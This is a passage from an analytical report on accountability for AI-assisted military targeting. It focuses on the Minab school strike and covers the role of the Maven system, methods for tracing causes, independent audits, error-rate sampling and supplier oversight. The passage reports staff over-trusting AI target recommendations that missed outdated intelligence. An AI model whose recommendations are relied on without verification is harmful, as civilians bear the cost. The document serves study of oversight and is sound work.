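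Pete Hegseth then cut most of the staff. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report that the office Congress had created was "dramatically scaled back". The most detailed figures come from a Bloomberg investigation of the Minab strike, summarised by the partisan newsletter writer Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. By that account, the cut was about 90 per cent and left fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon. The team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, reportedly fell from ten people to one.

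No civilian harm official reviewed the school before the strike, which is unsurprising given the number of targets. The force struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, or 21 eight-hour working days. Ten people would need about two working days.

A review might have saved the school, because a specialist who opened a recent commercial image would probably have noticed the playground. But the review would have had to cover that site, and the specialist would have needed the authority to remove it from the target list. A law that only requires a review office to exist does not guarantee that coverage, that authority or enough staff.

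Before the strike, Hegseth had also moved to repeal the civilian-protection requirements, according to an impeachment resolution against him that the Republican congressman Thomas Massie filed in September (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The staff cuts do harm after a strike too, because the same specialists would have received allegations and looked for patterns among them.

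### Tracing the software's part

Suppose the launcher-recognition software flags a drilling rig, an officer approves the strike, and investigators confirm that the crew died. The investigators then need to find out whether the crew would be alive if the army had never bought the software.

Investigators start by recovering the strike record and a copy of every database as it stood on the day of the strike. Staff may since have corrected the entry that caused the mistake, and an investigator who looked only at the corrected version would not find the error.

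Engineers then run the same version of the system on the same inputs. If it labels the rig a launcher again, they change one input at a time. If replacing an old map with a new one removes the label, for example, the old map is the likely cause. If the system still applies the label with a clear picture and a correct map, the model itself is probably at fault. Because a language model's answers vary, engineers should run it perhaps 100 times and record how often it proposes the target.

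The next step is to work out what people would have done without the software. Asking the officer who approved the strike is of limited use, because someone who has just helped to kill a drilling crew may sincerely misremember and has reasons to blame the software. A better test is to give the file to other officers, hidden among ordinary cases, and remove the recommendation for half of the officers. If 4 of 20 approve the strike without the recommendation and 13 of 20 approve it with one, the software seems to have raised the chance of approval from 20 to 65 per cent. This is an estimate for officers in general, not for the one who made the decision. It also assumes that someone would have considered the rig as a target without the software, which may not be true.

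Investigators can then sort the causes.

| Cause | What to ask | Example with the drilling rig |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Was the information wrong before the software used it? | A map lists the yard as a military depot |
| Model | Did the software draw a wrong conclusion from sound information? | It labels a clear picture of the rig a launcher |
| Interface | Did the screen hide or distort something important? | A contradictory sensor reading sits behind a menu |
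| Human decision | Did someone have the information and time to stop the strike? | The officer sees the drill and approves anyway |
| Policy | Did orders, staffing or rules make the other errors likely? | Headquarters demands 40 decisions an hour |

Several of these can be true at once. If a new map alone or a slower queue alone would have saved the crew, the data failure and the policy failure were both necessary for the strike, and the army should fix both. It makes little sense to attribute 70 per cent of the strike to one and 30 per cent to the other.

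### What AI did in Minab

Bad data is the best-supported cause. Crust News reports that a preliminary inquiry found Central Command had used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the Guard site in one compound, but by 2016 there was a fence and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

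An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and noted it in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

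Several early accounts cleared the software because the wrong entry existed whether or not the military used AI to choose its targets. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong, and officials described a human error to The New York Times. An analysis relayed by heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* blamed old data combined with very fast, software-supported targeting, but cleared language models.

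EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources later gave AI a larger role. They said the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. According to Erfan's summary, some staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

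These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The old entry explains why the school looked like a target, and trust in Maven may explain why nobody checked again. "Humans, not AI" also divides the blame poorly, because the humans reportedly expected the AI to do the checking. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but the article describes three failures, and reliance on AI is only one of them.

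Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. Companies often improve products after accidents, so the change alone doesn't prove the old version was defective, but it does suggest that such a check was technically possible. By November, Palantir was making civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

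The role of language models is less clear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether Claude suggested the school, only summarised records about it, or had nothing to do with it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a system that combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications, picked the unit best placed to attack and proposed how it should do so. Any of these functions could have used the school's file in a different way.

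A person probably approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed so. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered the attack. It is not known what the approving officer saw. The screen might have shown a seven-year-old picture with its date in large type, or with no date. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

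The missed reviews are evidence that slower work without Maven would not have saved the children, since staff had years to correct the entry and did not. But those reviewers may not have been deciding whether to bomb the building. Investigators could test whether slower work would have helped by giving experienced targeting staff the file exactly as it stood on 27 February, with hours for each site and no recommendation. If most of them opened a current image and spotted the school, both the fast process and the old data were causes.

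The pace was a choice. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI largely worked as programmed but that people may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for military victory. Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

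### The inquiry that nobody outside can read

In March, Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which the military usually does to make an inquiry more independent (Al-Monitor, 2026). Investigators were to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Central Command received their findings in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said it then needed to look further because the failures went back years. On 19 May, the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

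By 23 October the Pentagon had neither released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike nor announced a release date. In July CNN reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official as saying that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg's sources said that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. Common Dreams also covered the plan in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

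The unpublished report is said to blame flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what evidence supports the claim about AI. Investigators may have found logs of officers approving targets in seconds, or the claim may be the opinion of a few witnesses.

Delay also gives leaders more time to influence the result. Researchers who had studied military inquiries wrote in Just Security that the signals senior leaders send about what they want can shape an inquiry's scope and outcome. While the Minab inquiry was under way, Hegseth told reporters that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. An officer on the inquiry might reasonably have wondered whether senior leaders would welcome a harsh finding.

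Outside bodies with less access reached legal conclusions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence amounted to a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It described the school as "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database as worse than "mere negligence". The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible. These legal conclusions don't depend on how much Maven contributed, because commanders had to verify the target whichever tool proposed it.

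At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned about the speed of AI targeting. Oliverio reported that witnesses also said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The Minab strike fits that concern if a person approved it. But it can't show how often approval fails, because nobody has published how many wrong targets officers caught that day.

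### One strike and many

Even a complete investigation of one wrong strike can usually establish only a probability that the software caused the error. Suppose that 5 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target when officers use the software, and 2 per cent when they do similar work without it. In 1,000 strikes, the software would raise the number of wrong targets from about 20 to 50, but nobody could say which 30 it had added. If the software never prevents a mistake that people would have made, the chance that any one of the 50 would not have happened without it is about 60 per cent.

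Investigators can establish some things by comparing many strikes that they can't establish from a single one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 2 per cent, they need about 590 strikes of each kind. O'Connor writes that the number of targets struck in Iran reached 13,000 within a month, so there are plenty of cases. Investigators would have to check what each sampled strike hit. Checking whether a name belonged on a list, as was reportedly done for the Lavender sample, would not be enough.

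Investigators can also look for one cause across many targets. They could pick 200 of the 13,000 targets at random and compare each database entry with a recent overhead picture. If four were schools, clinics or homes labeled as military, the best estimate would be 260 such sites among the 13,000, with a likely range of about 70 to 650. Investigators could do this without visiting Iran, but they would miss errors that can't be seen from above, such as a barracks that now shelters displaced families.

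As in an impact assessment, strikes prepared with AI have to be compared with similar strikes prepared without it. If a force uses AI in its fastest bombardments and leaves slow, closely watched strikes to people, the pace could explain the whole difference in civilian deaths. Staff could avoid this problem by preparing a random tenth of targets without the software's recommendations.

Undercounting can also distort the comparison. If investigators find only a fifth of the 50 wrong strikes made with the software, because the pace left them little time, and half of the 20 made without it, they will count ten of each. The software will look harmless although it more than doubled the number of mistakes. To avoid this, investigators should randomly sample strikes made with and without the software and search equally hard at each site, including those where nobody has complained.

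## Independent audit: who examines, and with what access

The general who led the Minab inquiry came from outside Central Command but still served under the defence secretary, whose department had not released the findings by late October. An independent audit is an examination by people who neither built, bought nor use the system and do not answer to those who did. Few auditors of military AI fit that description completely, so it helps to ask four questions about each one:

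1. Who appoints the auditors?
2. Who pays them?
3. Who can withhold information from them?
4. Who can stop them from publishing?

An auditor may not have both access to records and freedom to publish. A professor with a private grant can publish anything but may never see a strike log, while a government inspector with a security clearance can read the log but may not be allowed to disclose its contents.

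### Official auditors and outside researchers

| Auditor | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Who can withhold information | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Pentagon, from money that Congress votes | The law gives the office access, but weapons programmes can respond slowly | The Pentagon can take reports off its website, though Congress must still receive them |
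| Pentagon's inspector general | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Pentagon, from money that Congress votes | The defence secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must hear of it | Officials who classify the report |
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The president, with the Senate's consent, for 15 years | Congress | Agencies can delay or dispute access, especially to intelligence | Officials who classify the material |
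| UK National Audit Office | The monarch, after a vote in the House of Commons, for ten years | Parliament | The ministry can dispute what the auditors reasonably need | Nobody can stop a whole report, but secret material stays out |
| Outside researchers | Themselves | Donors, universities or readers | The military can withhold everything | Nobody, unless they accepted limits in return for access |

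Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. In a letter to Hegseth, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, write that the office reports directly to the defence secretary and to Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They add that if its annual report is classified or restricted, the director must also give Congress a version without restrictions.

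In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require. He described such work as "redundant" and "nonessential" and said the office slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. Warren and Norcross, who also cite GAO, give the starting number as 126, so the two counts may cover different posts. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. Even with the lower starting count, the number of programmes per post rose from about three to almost six, then fell to just under four.

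Staff told GAO that they had taken on extra programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. An expert on naval guns may not think to ask whether a recognition model has changed since its last test. The staff also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the order had stopped a contractor's work. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified files.

Some military AI may never come under the office's oversight. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's fast route for prototyping and fielding. The office's staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

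The next cut would be to the office's budget. Congress provided $336.1 million for fiscal year 2026, but *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document the Pentagon issued under its new secondary name, the Department of War, requests $112.4 million for 2027. That would save about $224 million out of a research and testing budget of almost $344 billion. Congress had already required the Pentagon to request enough for the office to do its legal duties. A strong legal mandate is therefore of limited use if the department being examined can propose cutting the examiner's budget by two thirds.

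By 31 July 2026, the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Warren and Norcross. They demanded an explanation, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has posted copies online (POGO (2026)). The negotiated defence bill from the U.S. House of Representatives has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, but the bill was not yet law when negotiators released it.

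Inspectors general have a stronger right to look inside a program. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW OIG, 2026) cites a law that gives the Pentagon's inspector general access to whatever staff and materials the office considers necessary. But inspectors general lack job security. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

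GAO does better on appointment and pay, since it works for Congress and its head serves for 15 years. The Pentagon saw a draft of the report on the test office and sent technical comments, which GAO used where it thought appropriate. Sharing a draft is a sensible way to catch mistakes, as long as the auditors decide which comments to accept. But GAO can only recommend changes, and Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 recommendations in a GAO report from the previous December.

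Britain's National Audit Office has similar strengths. Its job is to examine whether departments spend money well, so an audit of targeting errors would need a broad reading of "value for money" or a new mandate from Parliament. The Ministry of Defence examines the technology more directly. In November 2025 it launched the AI Model Arena, a pilot platform that tests models against the ministry's benchmarks for reliability and security. The results could help outside auditors, but the ministry that wants the AI also runs the platform.

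Outside researchers are the most free to publish their findings but have the least access. Airwars could name most of the dead in Minab without anyone's permission, but it could not see what Maven had recommended.

### What audits of Maven have covered

The Pentagon's inspector general has evaluated Project Maven at least twice. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined four contracts and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. It found that officials had monitored them properly, but that the Maven team had not written down its methods, so the project could lose them when staff left. The team then wrote procedures, and the inspector general closed its related recommendation.

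This audit usefully showed that officials checked what the contractors delivered, but it examined contract management and did not report how often the software mistook civilians for fighters.

A second evaluation examined work closer to operations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and drone imagery, had taken over much of Maven. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) announced an assessment of how effectively the agency had brought Maven into its intelligence work and supplied it to the military. According to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*, the Pentagon's inspector general began the evaluation on its own initiative, which is a good sign because no commander chose the subject, and the agency's inspector general joined it.

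The evaluators finished on 10 February 2026, 17 months after they began and 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. Their report is classified. The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026) lists one recommendation, which is still open and also classified. It might concern outdated intelligence, staff training or something unrelated to targeting, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators missed the problem or warned about it.

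NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) states that from April to September 2025, while the evaluation was under way, the agency did not try to interfere with its inspector general's independence. This is mildly reassuring, although the agency's director appoints that inspector general.

The Pentagon's inspector general has also examined the office that leads the department's AI work. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s...* (2024) found the office overdue on some of its work. In June 2026 the inspector general began checking what officials had done about open recommendations from several evaluations, including this one and the classified one on Maven. None of these audits has produced a public error rate for Maven's recommendations.

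### Why known incidents cannot give an error rate

Suppose officers approve 6,000 of the launcher software's recommendations in six months, each approval leads to a strike, and 12 of those strikes are later found to have hit the wrong target. The error rate is 0.2 per cent (12 out of 6,000) only if every error was found.

Let *N* be the number of approved recommendations, *e* the share that were wrong, and *d* the share of errors that are discovered. The number of known incidents is then *N* × *e* × *d*. With 12 known incidents and 6,000 approved recommendations, *e* × *d* = 0.002, which many pairs of values satisfy.

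| Share of errors that come to light | Error rate | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | 12 |
| 10% | 2% | 120 |
| 1% | 20% | 1,200 |

Investigators could study the 12 incidents for a year and learn much about their causes, but they still would not know which row was true.

Trends in known incidents can mislead as well. If a new version halves the error rate while a better reporting system triples the share of errors that are reported, known incidents rise by 50 percent. A commander who looked only at the incident count might go back to the more dangerous version.

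A random sample solves much of this problem because auditors look for errors in cases that nobody has complained about. Suppose they examine all 12 incidents, plus 300 strikes chosen at random from the other 5,988. In the sample they find nine wrong targets, or 3 per cent, so they estimate about 180 among the 5,988. Adding the 12 known incidents gives 192, or 3.2 per cent of all 6,000. With a sample of this size, the true total probably lies between about 95 and 350.

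The auditors have to keep the two groups separate in the calculation because they included the 12 incidents knowing that something had gone wrong in each. If they counted 21 errors in 312 cases, they would report an error rate of 6.7 per cent, about twice the better estimate.

The auditors may also be unable to identify some targets. If 60 of the 300 remain unidentified, the error rate in the sample could be from 3 to 23 per cent. The auditors should publish both ends of this range.

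### A six-monthly audit

An audit of the launcher software should cover every step from sensor to strike, including the databases, the screen, the officers' workload and the supplier's updates. Auditors who examined only the model could miss a queue of 40 proposals or a database entry that still lists a school as a barracks.

The sample has to include recommendations that officers rejected, because these show whether the human check works. Suppose officers approved 6,000 of 10,000 recommendations and rejected the other 4,000. The auditors estimate that 192 of the approved targets were wrong, then check 200 of the rejected ones.

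If 170 of those 200 were wrong, officers probably rejected about 3,400 wrong targets and caught about 95 per cent of the software's errors. If only eight were wrong, they rejected about 160 and caught about 45 per cent. Rejecting 40 per cent of the recommendations at random would have caught almost as many, so in this second case the human check does almost nothing, even though the number of wrong strikes is the same in both.

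The auditors should draw the sample themselves, without telling the command beforehand which cases they will choose. They also need to check that the log is complete, for example by comparing it with a record that the targeting staff do not control, such as the number of munitions that left the stores. If 6,100 munitions left the stores and the log accounts for only 6,000, the auditors should find out what happened to the other 100 before they estimate anything.

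Nobody could audit every recommendation from a large system. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them, according to figures from the Bloomberg journalist Manson, reported by GZERO Media (2026). Reviewing one day's 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would take more than 100 people an eight-hour day. By contrast, the audit of the launcher software would take about 1,740 hours, or 11 people working for a month, if each sampled case takes three hours and each known incident takes 20.

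Six months is a reasonable interval for a slow conflict, and it matches the life of the launcher certificate. It would have been too long in Iran, where the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. The auditors should therefore do a small check in the first week of any campaign and a full audit after six months or 5,000 strikes, whichever comes first. They should also return after a major update.

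| Reader | What to provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| The command | The flaw, the versions and units affected, and any pending targets that may be wrong | Within a day of finding it |
| Legislators | The full classified report, the command's reply, every refusal of access, and the name of the official who accepted each remaining risk | As soon as the auditors finish |
| The public | The number of cases examined, the error rate and its range, civilian deaths found, unresolved cases, and recommendations still open | On a date fixed before the audit begins |

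The auditors have to tell the command first because people may die while they are still writing the report. But the command's reply should not delay the other two versions of the report. If the audit finds unreported deaths, the force should try to contact the families before the public summary appears.

### Secrecy, trade secrets and the shortage of auditors

Armed forces have the same reason to hide some audit findings as to hide red-team results. AI may strengthen the case for secrecy because it can combine small details from many documents. The Pentagon removed its old test reports out of concern that adversaries could use AI to exploit them, according to *Пентагон закрыл доступ к отчетам об испытаниях оружия* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал.

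Auditors with security clearances should have access to everything, and the public should get a summary. The summary can include the overall error rate and the number of civilians killed without revealing how to fool the sensor. If the force withholds a finding, it should at least disclose that in the summary, and someone outside the command should decide whether the reason is good enough. Taking down reports that had been public for years protects less, since any serious adversary could already have copied them.

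Suppliers also have secrets, and Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the contract is a critical place to deal with them. The contract determines what a supplier must deliver, what it must prove, including its claims about test results, and who is accountable for which failures. Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish their expectations on error rates, documentation and testing, so that companies can meet them from the start instead of rebuilding a finished product.

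The Pentagon had a similar idea in 2022, when it planned standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what to do when a system cannot meet the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin say it is unclear how such guidance works once officials shorten the buying process. Officials could easily leave out an audit clause, so making one compulsory would be safer.

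The contract for the launcher software could let auditors run the fielded version on their own images and read the full history of updates and failed tests. The same terms would bind subcontractors. The supplier could ask the auditors to remove code or training methods from a report, but not an embarrassing error rate. It could also reasonably object to an auditor who works for a competitor. The auditors' rights need to cover every update, because a company that sells AI as a continuous service may never deliver a final version.

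A shortage of experts is harder to fix by adding a clause. An auditor of targeting software needs to understand machine learning, targeting and civilian life in the region, and usually needs a clearance that takes months to obtain. Few people meet all of these requirements, so a team with mixed expertise is more realistic. Several agencies could share one team, and governments could clear university researchers before a war begins. Audits also need money, and the cuts to the Pentagon's test office were a step in the wrong direction.

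Auditors who work alongside the same engineers for years may grow close to them and come to admire them, and may hope for a job with the supplier. Moving auditors every three years would help, but it would lose knowledge. GAO found that the test office's senior deputies, whose posts Hegseth's order eliminated, had kept its work going when administrations and directors changed. A compromise is to keep a few permanent experts and have a second team, which has never met the program's staff, repeat a tenth of the cases without seeing the first team's answers. Banning auditors from working for the supplier for two years afterwards would reduce the temptation to favor it in the hope of a job.

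### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Auditors also need to know who controls the model they are examining. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive action against a prominent American technology company.

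The dispute was about who may limit a model's use. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should decide how to fight within the law, and that a commander cannot depend on a tool whose maker may object in the middle of a battle. But a requirement that use be lawful is a weak limit when states disagree about what the law requires, as they do on autonomous weapons, and when the customer's own lawyers interpret it in secret. A supplier may also know better than its customer whether a model is reliable enough for a particular job.

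It seems fair for a company to set limits before it signs a contract, and for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere if it dislikes those limits. Punishing the company for its limits could damage later audits, because other suppliers may decide it is risky to admit what their models should not do.

NSPM-11's rule against material changes to a model without the government's approval protects crews from sudden changes in its behaviour, but it also lets the government hold up a safety fix. Auditors should see every request to change the model, including those that officials refused, and test the versions before and after each change.

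Neither side's victory would settle who may inspect. A company whose model runs on a classified network may not see what officers ask it, while the Pentagon may not see how the company trained it. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal from a former Google DeepMind researcher, tries to give the supplier more sight of how its customers use its models. Its main terms for targeting are:

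- A supplier that is asked to accept all lawful uses could read the government's legal analysis of the planned use.
- A neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, would verify compliance.
- The model would run on the supplier's cloud, where the supplier could monitor it and suspend it.
- A seven-member review body inside the company would examine sensitive contracts before signature, and a sample of the others each year.

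The neutral auditor is the best part of the plan, although either side could delay an audit by rejecting every candidate. The review body does worse on the four questions. The company's chief scientist would appoint it, the company would pay it, and its yearly report would go to the company's AI employees, not to the public. It could not block a contract. Its findings would be legally privileged, and the company could waive that privilege when disclosure suited it.

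The power to suspend the model is the most difficult term. Suspension could stop a tool that was killing the wrong people, but could also leave a unit without software it relied on to find incoming rockets. The proposal reduces that risk by exempting defences against incoming munitions. For other uses, a contract could let the supplier or the auditor demand a suspension, require a named official to answer within hours, and require any refusal to be reported to legislators.

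A yearly sample of contracts is also much weaker than a sample of decisions. A contract may require careful human judgement while the officers using the model have six minutes for each target. The proposed review accounts for this danger by covering the time available for each decision and the number of recommendations per reviewer, but somebody would have to open the strike logs to check whether the figures in the paperwork are true.

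### Outside evaluators at AI companies

An AI company can also invite outsiders to test its models, which adds to what a government auditor learns. How useful this testing is depends on the terms of the invitation.

| Term | Weak access | Strong access |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The public version, through an ordinary account | The version that troops use, with its settings and hidden instructions |
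| Records | A summary written by the company | Training records, monitoring logs and past incidents |
| People | One contact in the press or policy office | Any engineer the evaluators ask to see |
| Publication | The company approves the report | The company can remove only agreed kinds of secret, and the report marks each removal |
| Delay | Until the company is ready | A fixed number of days, except while engineers repair a dangerous flaw |

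The terms on publication deserve as much attention as those on access. If a company can suppress their report, evaluators who spend three months inside it and find a serious fault may be less useful to the public than a researcher with an ordinary account. Even narrow removals can change the conclusion a reader draws. If the company deletes the two worst examples as confidential, a reader may think the evaluators' concerns were unfounded. Evaluators should therefore be free to state whether the removals affect their overall judgement.

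Even evaluators with the strongest access at a company can examine only part of a targeting system. They can learn how a model answers a question about a suspected launcher, but the military controls access to the map the model received, the officer's screen and the result of the strike. A government auditor can examine these, but not the training records if the supplier withholds them. The two would have to share their findings, so at least some of the company's evaluators would need clearances.

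### Whether other countries could check

An international body could check a country's review procedures more easily than its software. In civil aviation, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited how well governments supervise safety since 1999, and it publishes results for each country. A similar body for military AI could check whether a state has a review office, how many people work there and whether they have ever refused a weapon. States might accept this more readily than an inspection of their drones. Goussac and Boulanin suggest the smaller step of adding military AI procurement to the agenda of international talks, where states could compare what they demand from suppliers.

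A rival state would want stronger proof, which is difficult to provide for software. Inspectors can rely on a count of missiles because a state needs months and a factory to build more, but it can replace a drone's software in minutes. Suppose a country has promised that its 200 drones will attack only targets chosen by a person, but 20 of them carry software that chooses its own. If inspectors pick 20 drones at random and compare the digital fingerprint of each one's software with that of the approved version, they have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. The check covers only the software installed at the time, so the country could still change it that evening without being detected.

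Engineers could fit each drone with a chip that blocks unapproved software and records every version. Inspectors would have to trust the chip, even though the inspected country would probably have made or at least installed it. The country would also worry that a rival who studies the recognition software closely may learn how to fool it.

Verification may be more practical after an incident. A state could deposit a fingerprint of each approved version of the software with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the software by itself. If a drone later struck a hospital, the state could give the software to a laboratory that both sides trusted, which could check it against the deposited fingerprint and test it. Showing that the drone was running this version that day would also require a signed record sent by the drone before impact. A hostile state could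 refuse to hand anything over, but other governments would know that it had broken its promise to do so.
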